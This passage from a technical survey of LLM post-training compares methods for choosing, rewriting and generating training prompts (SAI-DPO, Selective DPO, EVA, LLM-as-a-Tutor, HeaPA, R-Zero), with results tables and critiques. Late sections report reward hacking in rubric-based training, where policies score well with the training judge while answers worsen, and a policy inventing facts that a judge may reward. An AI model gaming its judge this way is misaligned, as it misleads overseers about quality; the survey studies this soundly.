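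Random selection used more data and compute than SAI-DPO. Both methods drew the same number of problems, but SAI-DPO dropped the easiest 30%, so it trained on 48,000 pairs in total, while random selection trained on 67,000. For a 7-billion-parameter model, a round took about 5.3 hours with SAI-DPO and 7.0 with random selection. When SAI-DPO kept all its pairs, it also had 67,000, and its average rose to 53.7, which was 1.4 points above random selection. But that lead came entirely from AIME, where SAI-DPO solved 11 problems and random selection solved 5.

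These totals also suggest that probing for weak areas didn't find more usable problems, because about 42% of the 160,000 problems drawn produced a preference pair with either method.

The random-selection baseline also gets new problems and new responses each round, so the experiments test how to choose problems, not whether to refresh them. Rao and colleagues report no run on a set of pairs fixed before training. The closest comparison moves from easy to hard problems using difficulty ratings from another language model. It averaged 50.8, 1.5 points below random selection.

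A model trained with proximal policy optimization on 400,000 problems reached 55.0. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that SAI-DPO doesn't surpass this result, and present it as a less resource-intensive alternative to online reinforcement learning.

#### Which parts of the method mattered

The ablations give only weak evidence that each component helps. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the full method averaged 53.4, compared with 51.4 without the knowledge categories, 52.4 without the difficulty measure, 51.9 with 50 categories and 52.2 with 250. But the full method solved 28 of the 40 AMC problems, and no other variant solved more than 26. If that result was lucky, it would make every other variant look worse. On the six larger tests, removing either component made almost no difference.

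Filtering the finished pairs had a much clearer effect. In runs of 34,000 pairs each, training on the harder half gave an average score of 51.4, compared with about 43 for the easier half, and did better on all eight benchmarks. Dropping the easiest 30% of pairs reduced training time and lowered the average by only 0.3 points. In these experiments, measuring difficulty under the current policy was useful mainly after the policy had written its answers, for deciding which pairs to train on.

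### When difficult pairs do harm

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) recommend the opposite filter in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. Their method, Selective DPO, drops the hardest preference pairs and trains on the easiest. It uses existing collections of general instructions, in which each instruction has a preferred and a rejected response, so it can't measure difficulty by pass rate.

They start from the margin by which DPO training has come to favor the preferred response:

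m = β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred response, y_l the rejected one, π the model in training and π_ref the frozen reference copy. A pair's *learned step* is the first training step after which m stays above 0.4. It is measured on pairs the model doesn't train on. Gao and colleagues tracked 300 such pairs through 40 runs, ten for each of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The models learned the pairs in much the same order, even when the training data differed.

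Finding the learned step requires testing the model after every update, so the paper uses *validation loss* as a substitute. This is the value of −log σ(m) at the end of training, where σ is the logistic function. It equals 0.69 when training has not separated the two responses, falls to 0.51 when m is 0.4, and exceeds 0.69 when training has moved the model toward the rejected response. The average correlation between validation loss and the learned step was about 0.93 for each model.

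To score a whole dataset, the method splits it into random halves, trains one model on each half and uses each model to score the pairs it hasn't seen. Doing this for three different splits produces six models and three scores per pair. The final model trains on the pairs with the lowest average loss, usually half of the dataset, from easiest to hardest. Training six models on half the data each takes as much training as three ordinary DPO epochs, and the final run adds another half epoch.

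#### The experiments

Gao and colleagues first trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in three ways: on all pairs in random order, on all pairs from easy to hard, and on only the easier 50% or 60% in random order. They tuned the learning rate for the first and used it for all three. Models did better on easy pairs, and performance declined when the sorted runs reached the difficult ones. On UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4%. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so most of the benefit came from leaving out difficult pairs.

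They then tested Selective DPO on AlpacaEval 2. Mistral-7B had a length-corrected score of 27.1%, compared with 15.1% for ordinary DPO, and Llama-3-8B scored 24.9%, compared with 18.2%. Without the correction, the gains were larger, at 16.4 and 9.8 points, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favor longer responses. The ordinary DPO scores came from an earlier paper with its own training settings, so the comparison of orderings is better controlled than this benchmark comparison, although its win rates are not corrected for length.

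Filtering out the difficult pairs can severely weaken a skill. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Mistral-7B scored 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Mathematics is common among the harder pairs, and the model also often gave correct answers in a conversational form that the test didn't accept. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%.

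The two filters are easier to reconcile given where the responses come from. In SAI-DPO, the policy has written both answers and has solved every retained problem at least once in eight attempts, so the "hard" pairs are within its reach. UltraFeedback's responses come from other models, and the difference between two responses may depend on knowledge the policy lacks. Dropping problems the policy always fails may therefore serve the same purpose as dropping the hardest pairs from a fixed dataset.

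#### Why the filter may need redoing

A model's size affects how much difficult data it can use. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on pairs sorted from easy to hard, with ten runs per size. They fitted a curve to the win rates and found that performance peaked after 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion one and 81% for the 14-billion one. If training also lets a model use more difficult data, a cutoff chosen at the start will later exclude useful pairs.

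This is an inference from model size, since Gao and colleagues did not measure difficulty again as a model improved. Models of different sizes mostly agreed on which pairs were easy, so a developer might be able to keep the old ranking as the model improves and move only the cutoff. But a 7-billion-parameter model did somewhat worse with a ranking from a 3-billion-parameter model than with its own, which suggests the order also depends on the model. Producing a new ranking takes six more training runs, whereas SAI-DPO gets its measurements from answers it needs anyway.

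### Difficult or mislabeled

A high validation loss can mean that a pair requires a skill the model lacks, or that an annotator marked the worse response as the better one. Mislabeled pairs should be removed regardless of the model's ability, but pairs that are too hard may become useful later. Gao and colleagues tried several ways to separate the two kinds.

They reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, reasoning that this would help if the labels were wrong, but performance still fell. Reversing every label also corrupts the correct ones. If 20% of the difficult pairs were mislabeled, 80% would be wrong after the reversal. The test therefore makes it unlikely that most of these labels were wrong, but it can't rule out that a minority were wrong and harmed training.

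In a more selective test, Gao and colleagues reversed only the labels that a separate reward model flagged as wrong. This raised Mistral-7B's length-corrected score only from 15.1% to 15.4%, so the errors the reward model could detect explain little of the damage. The researchers also tried other learning rates, and mixed random pairs into the sorted batches in case the model was forgetting what it had learned from the easy pairs. Neither change prevented the decline. The results for larger models fit the idea that difficult pairs exceed a model's capacity, although a larger model might also be less affected by wrong labels.

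Some examples show both kinds of pair. Gao and colleagues examined three pairs near the 60% mark in the ranking, around where performance started to fall. All three were correctly labeled but demanding, and they included a long addition and a translation from Japanese into Filipino. At the end of the ranking, one prompt asked the model to punctuate a short phrase. The rejected response did so, while the preferred one added an unrequested description of the coast of Alaska and British Columbia. Gao and colleagues concede that the hardest examples are likely mislabeled, unusual in style or conceptually complex. Without a human check of a larger sample, it is unclear how common each kind is.

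SAI-DPO has a similar weakness, even though a program does the labeling. If a stored answer is wrong and the policy occasionally makes the same mistake, the problem looks difficult, passes the filter and produces a pair with the labels reversed.

### When the policy supplies its own comparisons

In iterative DPO, the policy also determines which responses appear in the next round's comparisons. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that this feedback can make training oscillate or concentrate on a single response. They track the probabilities of possible responses to one fixed prompt, so their analysis covers response sampling but not prompt selection.

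Most of the analysis uses identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO with a simpler exact solution. If π_t(i) is the probability of response i in round t, the next policy is

π_{t+1}(i) ∝ π_t(i)^α · π_ref(i)^{1−α} · exp(η w_t(i))

Here w_t(i) is the probability that response i wins against a response sampled in round t. A fraction λ of the sampled responses comes from the current policy, and the rest come from a fixed source. The parameter α sets how closely the reference model follows the policy. The reference never changes when α is 0 and is always the latest policy when α is 1. The update strength η is the reciprocal of β in the DPO loss.

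#### Preferences that go in a circle

Suppose a prompt has three responses, A, B and C. People prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time and C to A 70% of the time. This can happen when the weight given to qualities such as accuracy and brevity varies between people or between comparisons. No response is best overall, and people would not prefer any other mix of the three to a policy that gave each a third of the time.

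Now suppose the policy produces A half the time and B and C a quarter each. Against the policy's own samples, C wins 55% of the time, A 50% and B 45%, because C does well against A, the most common response. Training raises the probability of C, but once C is common, B starts to win more often, and then A does. The policy never settles, even though each round follows the current preferences correctly. With α = 1, λ = 1 and η = 10, the formula gives C a probability of 73% after three rounds, B 92% after six and A 78% after eight.

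If a is the winning margin above one half (0.2 in this example), and both the original reference and the fixed source give each response a third of the time, the policy oscillates under IPO when

α² + a²η²λ²/3 > 1

For DPO, the corresponding condition is

α² + 16a²η²λ²/3 ≥ 1

Under DPO with a fixed reference and only the policy's own samples, the example oscillates once η exceeds about 2.2. SAI-DPO's β of 0.1 corresponds to η = 10. If each round instead uses the latest policy as its reference, α is 1, and any positive update strength causes oscillation when the policy's own samples are included.

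For IPO, Chen and colleagues prove that the policy converges for any preferences if

α + (ηλ/2)‖P − ½‖ < 1

P is the table of win probabilities. The last factor, a spectral norm, measures how far those probabilities are from even, and it is 0.35 in the example. With α = 0 and λ = 1, convergence is therefore guaranteed when η is below about 5.8. DPO has a similar but stricter condition.

These conditions suggest three remedies: weaker updates (a larger β in DPO), more responses from a source other than the current policy, and a reference closer to a fixed model. All three reduce the feedback from one round to the next, but they probably also slow the policy's improvement.

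#### Concentration on one response

Consistent preferences can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the responses have a clear ranking and a response's advantage never shrinks when its opponent ranks lower. If the reference always follows the policy, the probability of the top response approaches 1 and variety disappears. A partly fixed reference keeps some variety, but the policy still concentrates on fewer responses as updates get stronger or the reference follows it more closely.

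For example, suppose η = 10 and half of the sampled responses come from a fixed source. Suppose also that adjacent responses in the ranking differ by at least ten percentage points in their win rates against that source, and that the original reference gives all responses equal probability. The bound for DPO then guarantees that the top response eventually has a probability of at least 84% with α = 0.5, and above 99.9% with α = 0.9. Chen and colleagues warn that a more diverse fixed source cannot fundamentally prevent this concentration on the top response.

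Concentration does no harm if a prompt has one good answer, but for an open-ended request it removes acceptable alternatives. It also leaves fewer distinct responses to compare, so the model has less to learn from in later rounds.

#### How far the warning applies

Chen and colleagues built preference tables from human ratings of four real responses per prompt, then tested the theory on them. They found 118 cyclic tables and 4,924 with a consistent ranking. Stronger feedback increased both oscillation and concentration, as the theory predicts. But they only simulated the formula over 3,000 rounds and didn't train a language model. The cycles also arose because each comparison used a randomly chosen quality, such as correctness or verbosity, so they don't show how often people's overall preferences are cyclic.

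*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports a small test with an actual language model. In each cycle, the preferred responses came from the previous cycle's model, which had a trait such as misanthropy, and the rejected ones came from the initial model. The trait did not grow stronger when training restarted from the initial model each cycle. Restarting also resets the reference model, so this result is consistent with the advice to use a fixed reference.

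SAI-DPO's verifier prevents a cycle between correct and wrong answers, because a correct answer always wins and the method never compares two correct ones. The policy can still concentrate on certain forms of solution, since those that succeed more often will appear more often among the preferred answers. Choosing new problems doesn't remove this feedback, because the policy still writes both answers in every pair.

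## Making prompts harder once the model handles them: EVA and LLM-as-a-Tutor

SAI-DPO can measure how often the policy solves a problem because a program checks the answers. A request for a friendly email or a short story has no single correct answer, and so no exact pass rate. The trainer can instead judge saturation from the scores a reward model gives to several responses, or by asking a language model whether two responses differ in quality. Such prompts are also easy to modify, because a request for an email remains usable when someone adds a requirement, whereas changing a mathematics problem usually changes its answer.

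### EVA: new versions of informative prompts

Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, introduced EVA (Evolving Alignment via Asymmetric Self-Play). In the version for iterative DPO, the policy writes six responses to each prompt, and a fixed reward model scores them. The prompt's informativeness is the gap between the best and worst scores:

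info(x) = max_i r(x, y_i) − min_i r(x, y_i)

Here r(x, y_i) is the score of response y_i to prompt x. The method samples a quarter of the prompts, favoring those with large gaps, and a language model rewrites them in four successive rounds. Its instructions include adding constraints, requiring more reasoning and moving to a new topic. The next training set is 80% rewritten prompts and 20% original ones.

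EVA uses the gap as a proxy for regret, the difference between the policy's score and the best achievable score, because regret can't be measured directly. Prompts that are much too easy or much too hard should have small gaps. EVA therefore skips saturated prompts and writes variations on prompts whose gaps are still large.

Ye and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B-it, an open Google model, for one round of DPO on 10,000 mostly human-written prompts. They then compared several ways of supplying prompts for a second round. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult user requests, and GPT-4 compares the model's responses to those of an older GPT-4.

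| Prompts in the second round | Arena-Hard win rate (%) | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No second round | 51.6 | 55.01 |
| Large gaps favored, no rewriting | 55.3 | 54.22 |
| Rewritten, chosen uniformly | 57.5 | 53.43 |
| Rewritten, small gaps favored | 52.3 | 53.84 |
| Rewritten, large gaps favored (EVA) | 60.1 | 55.35 |
| New human prompts | 59.8 | 55.74 |

On Arena-Hard, the rewritten prompts worked about as well as the same number of new human ones, which is useful to a developer who has no unused prompts left. Combining selection with rewriting scored 4.8 points higher than selection alone and 2.6 points higher than rewriting uniformly chosen prompts. However, Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so sampling error is about two points, and the runs used one random seed. The length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2 hardly changed. Longer answers may explain part of the Arena-Hard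 gain over the first round, since average response length rose from 651 to 733. They explain less of the difference from training on new human prompts, where the average was 718.

Favoring prompts with a high variance in reward gave only 54.8% on Arena-Hard, more than five points lower than using the gap. Ye and colleagues report that the two measures are only weakly correlated. But for six scores, the variance always lies between a twelfth and a quarter of the squared gap, so the two measures should usually pick similar prompts. The difference in their results suggests that single runs are less stable than they appear in the table.

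Further rounds of EVA raised the win rate to 62.0% and then 62.2%. One possible reason Ye and colleagues give for the slowdown is that the reward model scores unfamiliar prompts poorly. Poor scores would give the policy bad training signals and lead EVA to choose the wrong prompts to rewrite.

### LLM-as-a-Tutor: one added constraint

Kim and colleagues designed LLM-as-a-Tutor to harden the saturated prompts that EVA skips. A small gap can mean that the responses are all equally good or all equally bad, so EVA's poor result with small gaps is not necessarily evidence against this approach. The tutor, a language model larger than the policy, is supposed to modify a prompt only if the responses are both similar and good.

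Before training, the tutor writes a rubric for each prompt. The rubric lists weighted criteria, such as whether an email covers every point requested. During training, a judge scores each response from 0 to 100 on each criterion, and the weighted average of these scores is the reward for GRPO. In the experiments, the same model served as tutor and judge.

At the start of each epoch, the policy writes two responses to every prompt. The tutor checks both for errors, omissions and superficial treatment, then compares them. It may call the prompt saturated only if both responses are strong, take nearly the same approach and are equally good. Its instructions tell it to answer "no" by default, including when in doubt.

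If the answer is yes, the tutor adds one requirement about content, situation, style or format that neither response attempted, and writes one or two criteria for it. The original text and criteria stay in place, and the weights are rescaled to sum to one. In the next epoch, the tutor examines the extended prompt and can add another requirement.

Because GRPO normalizes scores within each group, the new criterion can determine the update even if its weight is small. If all eight rollouts meet every other criterion and four also meet the new one, those four get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1, whatever the new criterion's weight. A badly chosen constraint could therefore determine everything the policy learns from that prompt.

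#### A prompt before and after

One training prompt asked for a friendly email to an employee returning to work. The email had to express hope that the employee's daughter Lila was feeling better, explain that company policy required a doctor's note for absences of more than two days, and close with pleasantries. Every rollout scored 100. The tutor then added a request for the name of the policy.

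After the change, the mean score on the original criteria alone was 92.5, with a standard deviation of 14.9. Six rollouts at 100, one at 80 and one at 60 would give these figures. The extra requirement had therefore made the policy less reliable at the original task, which restored a training signal even without counting the new criterion.

The example also shows a weakness, because the prompt never gives the policy's name and a model can only invent one or leave a blank. In the rollout that Kim and colleagues present as successful, the model wrote the placeholder "[Company Policy Name]" and scored 100 on the original criteria. In another, it told the employee to consult a supervisor and scored 60.

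### Results against fixed and rewritten prompts

Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with Qwen3-8B as both tutor and judge. They sampled 4,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and trained for three epochs. The tests were FollowBench, AdvancedIF and InfoBench, which measure how well responses meet detailed requirements. The table shows the average of five scores from these tests, first with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as the evaluating judge and then with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

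| Training | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.12 | 52.05 |
| Fixed prompts and rubrics | 50.51 | 53.54 |
| Prompts hardened regardless of the policy | 50.24 | 52.91 |
| Fixed prompts, rubrics adapted to the policy | 51.04 | 54.24 |
| EVA, re-implemented | 51.04 | 54.16 |
| LLM-as-a-Tutor | 51.96 | 55.07 |

With GPT-5-mini as judge, training on fixed prompts gained 1.39 points and LLM-as-a-Tutor gained 2.84, which was 0.92 more than EVA. The re-implementation of EVA used GRPO and rubric scores instead of the original's DPO and reward model, and Qwen3-8B rewrote the prompts instead of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The result therefore compares two ways of choosing and changing prompts in the tutor's setting, and is weak evidence about EVA as originally published.

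An important control adapts only the rubrics, adding criteria aimed at weaknesses in the policy's responses without changing the prompt. It did as well as EVA and beat the tutor on InfoBench, 74.19 to 73.59. But the tutor had a higher average, which is consistent with Kim and colleagues' argument that no rubric can recover a signal if the responses don't differ in quality.

Each method had only one training run. The standard errors, about 0.1 to 0.4 points for the averages, come from evaluating the same trained model five times, so they leave out the variation between training runs. The tutor's lead over fixed prompts is about four times the standard error of that difference, while its lead over EVA is only about twice the standard error. The model trained on hardened prompts scored 0.27 points below the one trained on fixed prompts, too small a difference to show that hardening prompts without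 regard to the policy does harm.

The full run took 19.22 hours on four H100 GPUs, 15% longer than the 16.73 hours for fixed prompts. Generating and examining the response pairs took 1.81 of the additional 2.49 hours. The experiments don't include a control matched for compute, which would give the fixed-prompt run another 15% of training.

### How much the trigger contributed

The ablation averages use only three scores, one from each benchmark, so they aren't comparable with the averages above. Fixed prompts score 42.02 on this three-score average.

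| How prompts change | Average of three scores | Gain over fixed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint added to every prompt | 42.13 | 0.11 |
| Constraint added to a random 28% | 42.82 | 0.80 |
| Trigger uses Qwen3-8B's responses | 42.81 | 0.79 |
| Trigger uses low variance in rewards | 42.54 | 0.52 |
| Trigger uses similarity of responses | 42.61 | 0.59 |
| Tutor's trigger, new constraint replaces the old one | 42.39 | 0.37 |
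| Tutor's trigger, whole prompt rewritten | 42.88 | 0.86 |
| Tutor's trigger, constraint appended | 43.19 | 1.17 |

Adding constraints to randomly chosen prompts achieved about two thirds of the tutor's gain. The tutor scored 0.37 points higher than random choice and 0.31 higher than rewriting the whole prompt. If the errors on the three benchmarks are independent, these differences have evaluation noise of about 0.3 points, so either lead could be due to noise. Adding a constraint to every prompt in every epoch produced almost no gain, which suggests that how often constraints are added matters, even if the choice of prompts matters less.

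The comparison with random choice also doesn't isolate the effect of the trigger. In the random arm, the tutor wrote each constraint from the prompt alone, whereas in the full method it had also read two of the policy's responses and could require something they lacked. The tutor also worked from the prompt alone in the arms that added constraints to every prompt or selected prompts by variance or similarity. A better control would let the tutor read the responses in every arm and change only which prompts receive a constraint.

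### What the trigger detects

The tutor marked 25.8% of the prompts as saturated on its first pass. Over eight rollouts per prompt, these had a mean reward of 90.76 and an average standard deviation of 6.15, compared with 78.24 and 10.04 for the others. The marked prompts were therefore easier for the policy, though most still produced some variation in scores.

All eight rollouts received the same score on only 91 (2.3%) of the 3,891 prompts with usable scores, so a rule that acted only on exact ties would rarely apply. On 84 of those 91, every rollout scored 100. About a quarter of the prompts had a standard deviation below 3, close to the share the tutor marked. But the marked prompts had an average standard deviation of 6.15, so many of them were not in that group. The tutor's comparisons and the judge's scores differed on which prompts were saturated, even though the same model produced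 both.

Kim and colleagues prefer pairwise comparison because earlier research found that language models distinguish responses better, and agree more with people, when they compare two than when they score each separately. But *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that models often picked a winner between responses of matched quality, and that irrelevant features such as an assertive tone changed their preferences more often in comparisons than in separate scores. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges that scored two responses almost equally still picked winners when forced to choose, and often changed their choice when asked again. The tutor's trigger doesn't force a choice, but it would miss saturated prompts if the tutor tended to pick a winner between equal responses.

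Sampling only two responses can cause the opposite error, because a prompt may look saturated when the policy still sometimes answers it weakly. If the policy writes a weak response one time in ten, both responses in a pair will be good 81% of the time, while all eight in a group of eight will be good 43% of the time. Kim and colleagues tried showing the tutor four or eight responses and found a similar gap in rewards between marked and unmarked prompts. Eight responses took 143 minutes per epoch, compared with 36 for two, so they kept two.

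Two equally bad responses are a more serious problem, because a prompt that is already too hard would become harder. Requiring both responses to be strong is meant to prevent this, and the high mean reward on marked prompts suggests that it usually works. None of the 3,891 prompts received zero on every rollout, and only seven had a constant score below 100. However, these scores also come from Qwen3-8B. If both responses repeat a false claim that the model doesn't detect as false, the tutor can rate them excellent and the judge can give them high scores.

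### When constraints accumulate

Repeatedly adding constraints could turn an ordinary request into one that nobody would write. Over three epochs, the tutor added 3,322 constraints, an average of 0.83 per prompt. It added none to 46% of prompts and the maximum of three to 6%. The share of prompts that gained a constraint was 25.8% in the first epoch and averaged about 29% over the next two, so the rate did not rise quickly. A longer run could still add many more, since the method never removes any. Kim and colleagues suggest removing or merging constraints on which every rollout gets the same score, but did not test this.

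GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash checked 441 of the constraints. Both rated at least 98.8% as compatible with the prompt and earlier constraints, and at least 96.6% as preserving the prompt's purpose. GPT-5-mini rated 90.7% as checkable without outside knowledge, and Gemini rated 93.6%. Neither assessed whether a real user would plausibly make the resulting request.

Even a compatible constraint can lead the model to neglect part of the original task. One prompt asked for a monologue covering seven causes of guilt, and the tutor added a requirement to include a personal anecdote. One rollout told a long story about an unwalked dog and left out the required passage about visiting grandparents. Keeping the original criteria lets the judge penalize such omissions.

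### One model as author and judge

Qwen3-8B writes the rubric, decides whether a prompt is saturated, adds the constraint and scores the responses, so an error in its judgment can affect every stage. In one example, it added a constraint to a prompt about five language-teaching methods, asking who originated each. The policy made up attributions, such as crediting Ivan Pavlov with Suggestopedia. The rollout that Kim and colleagues present as the better one also misattributed some of the methods. If Qwen3-8B gives such a rollout the higher score, GRPO makes the whole response more likely, including the false attributions.

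Both outside evaluation judges ranked LLM-as-a-Tutor first on average and on the same four of five scores, so the improvement doesn't depend on Qwen3-8B's preferences. But they evaluated only the finished models on benchmarks, so we can't tell from their scores how often Qwen3-8B rewarded the wrong response during training.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks more directly, by having three models from different developers re-score the policy's responses against the rubric that the training judge used. A criterion counts as met only if all three agree. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from another model family every 20 steps. A widening gap suggests that the policy is learning to score well with the training judge in particular.

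This can happen while the recorded reward looks good. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on medical consultations raised the rubric score, but two judges from other model families preferred the untrained model's answers, one in about two thirds of comparisons and the other in nearly all. A judge from the same family as the training judge found a smaller decline, so replacing Qwen3-8B with another Qwen model might not reveal the full problem.

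A wider spread of scores is also weak evidence that a new constraint has restored a useful signal. *HarnessRL* (Wang, Lin et al., 2026) compared rubric scores with a stronger judge's rankings during an ordinary GRPO run. The rubric gave no usable contrast for 27.6% of response pairs. For another 34.0%, its contrast did not reliably match quality, including 19.8% where the worse response scored higher.

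Wang and colleagues' method samples saturated tasks less often and revises criteria that reward superficial features. Before accepting such a revision, a separate step re-scores existing responses and rejects the revision if they would all receive the same score. The method also ensures that no single model call both proposes and accepts a change. In LLM-as-a-Tutor, one call makes the decision and writes the constraint, which enters training untested. Testing each constraint on a few rollouts with a different judge would be a natural addition, though it would take extra compute.

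### Beyond constraint-heavy instructions

All three benchmarks test whether a model can meet several requirements at once, the skill most directly trained by adding constraints. FollowBench even defines difficulty by the number of constraints. Random additions also succeeded, so much of the gain may come from practice with longer lists of requirements, whether or not the original prompts were saturated.

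Kim and colleagues also ran 32 creative writing prompts three times each. The tutor-trained model scored 5.38, compared with 5.21 for the model trained on fixed prompts and 4.98 before training. The score measures adherence to instructions, so it doesn't show whether the writing improved. The method remains untested on factual questions, conversations over several turns and safety. Testing factual questions is especially important because the policy made up names when a constraint required facts it lacked.

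The benchmark results also cover only a 1.7-billion-parameter policy with a tutor almost five times larger. With the same tutor, the share of prompts marked on the first pass rose from 8.1% for a 0.6-billion-parameter policy to 40.5% for a 4-billion-parameter one. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that the method adapts to stronger policies, for which more of the prompts are easy. The same rise would occur if the tutor could no longer detect the faults in a stronger policy's responses. Human comparisons of the response pairs that the tutor marks as equal could distinguish the two explanations.

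## Letting the model write its next problems: R-Zero and S4

A language model can write new mathematics or programming problems quickly, but getting correct answers is harder. HeaPA gets the answers from another language model, R-Zero from a vote among the policy's own attempts, and S4 from an interpreter that runs each problem as a program.

### HeaPA: new numbers in old problems

In *HeaPA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the policy writes two new versions of a problem from the current batch, changing only the numbers, and only slightly. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano then answers or rejects each version while training continues. Accepted versions join a pool of up to 100,000 problems, and the trainer tries them early to measure their difficulty. The trainer fills the rest of each batch with problems from around the boundary between the pool's harder and easier problems.

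Even a small change can make a problem unsolvable. If a triangle's sides are changed from 3, 4 and 5 to 3, 4 and 8, for example, the triangle cannot exist. GPT-5-nano rejected 27.7% of 281,000 candidates as ambiguous or unsolvable, and about 3% more for their format. Wang and colleagues checked 400 of the accepted problems by hand and estimated that 1.2% had wrong answers. That is about five problems, so the true rate could be roughly 0.4% to 3%.

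Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with HeaPA averaged 51.1% accuracy over seven benchmarks when using one mathematics collection and 44.0% when using another, compared with 46.5% and 39.9% for ordinary GRPO. A method that picked problems of medium difficulty from a fixed pool reached 50.3% and 43.5%, so most of the gain is available without new problems. Adding new versions of problems to ordinary GRPO, without better selection, gave 46.4% and 41.0%.

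The small advantage over the fixed pool also depends on accurate answers. When Wang and colleagues corrupted 1% of the answers to new versions, the average for the first collection fell to 50.0%, slightly below the fixed-pool method's average. With 5% corrupted, it fell to 48.2%.

### R-Zero: a challenger and a solver

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses no outside problems or answers. It starts with two copies of the same base model, a challenger that writes problems and a solver that answers them, and trains the two in turn.

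The challenger's prompt asks for a new competition problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The solver writes ten answers to each problem, and the most common answer becomes the label. If p̂ is the share of the ten answers that match the label, the challenger's reward is

r = max(0, 1 − 2|p̂ − ½| − c/B)

Here B is the number of problems in the batch, and c is the number in the same cluster of similarly worded problems. The last term discourages the challenger from writing similar problems. Without that term, a problem scores 1 if five of the ten answers agree, 0.6 if seven agree and 0.2 if nine agree. A problem in the wrong format scores 0.

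After five updates, the challenger writes 8,000 problems. The solver again answers each one ten times, and a problem enters the training pool only if three to seven answers match the most common one. The solver then trains on the pool with GRPO for 15 updates, earning a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the label and 0 for any other. The next round starts with the updated solver.

Huang and colleagues justify the target of one half with the variance bound from Bae and colleagues. But that bound concerns the share of correct answers, while p̂ here measures agreement with an answer that may be wrong.

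#### Scores and label accuracy by round

The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. The second column of scores is for the solver trained on problems from an untrained challenger.

| Base model | Before | Untrained challenger | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 44.4 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 51.9 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
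| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 27.8 | 28.2 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 37.8 | 38.2 | 38.5 |

Training the challenger added almost four points to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score in the first round. Ordinary GRPO on a labeled mathematics dataset brought the same model to 49.0%, about the same as three rounds of R-Zero. Training on the labeled data after two rounds of R-Zero brought it to 51.3%, so the self-written problems improved the model beyond what the labeled data achieved alone.

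Rounds 2 and 3 contributed much less, together adding 1.0 point for the smaller Qwen model and 1.3 for the larger one. Some of that gain may come from additional training alone. No control run trained the solver for the same number of further updates on problems from the first-round challenger.

Meanwhile, the labels became less accurate. Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each round and compared the labels with GPT-4o's answers, which they treated as correct. The labels matched for 79% of the questions in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. They also ran a version in which one model played both roles. The next table compares the two designs for Qwen3-4B, using labels from Google's Gemini as the standard.

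| Round | Two models: score | Two models: labels correct (%) | One model: score | One model: labels correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0 | 47.3 | 63.4 |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2 | 47.0 | 46.6 |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8 | 45.6 | 32.6 |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2 | 43.9 | 33.8 |

The two standards differ by up to 14 points, and neither model answers every question correctly, so the exact level is uncertain. The decline is clear by either standard. In VisPlay, another method that rewards uncertainty in the solver, label accuracy on questions about images also fell, from 72% to 61% over three rounds, according to *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026).

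Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to harder problems. The first-round solver answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly but 47% of the third round's. However, a rising share of ambiguous problems would also lower its score.

R-Zero argues that wrong labels are probably not the main reason the score dropped in round 4. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline when 70.6% of its labels were correct, whereas the 4-billion one kept improving until only 48.8% were. The paper suggests that training on self-generated data may also reduce variety or amplify a model's biases. But a smaller model may tolerate fewer wrong labels, so the different thresholds don't rule out wrong labels as the main cause. Repeating the later rounds with the same problems and corrected labels would be a better test.

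### Why ambiguous problems pass the filter

The challenger might write, "A square table has one chair on each side. In how many ways can four people sit down?" The answer is 24 if the chairs are distinct and 6 if rotations count as the same arrangement. A solver that uses each reading half the time will split its votes about evenly. The challenger then earns close to the maximum reward, and whichever answer happens to get more votes becomes the label.

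A problem with no answer can earn nearly as high a reward. Suppose the challenger asks for the area of a triangle with sides of 5 and 7 but gives no angle. If four of the ten answers come from assuming a right angle and the rest differ from one another, the label is 17.5, p̂ is 0.4 and the reward is 0.8.

The filter has the same weakness. With ten answers per problem, a problem with two equally likely readings enters the pool 89% of the time. A clear problem enters about 62% of the time if the solver gets it right in 70% of attempts, but only 7% of the time if the solver gets it right in 90%. If 100 of every 1,000 new problems have two readings and the rest are clear, the ambiguous ones make up 14% of the pool when the solver's accuracy on each clear problem is 70%. Their share rises to 59% if that accuracy improves to 90% and the challenger doesn't change.

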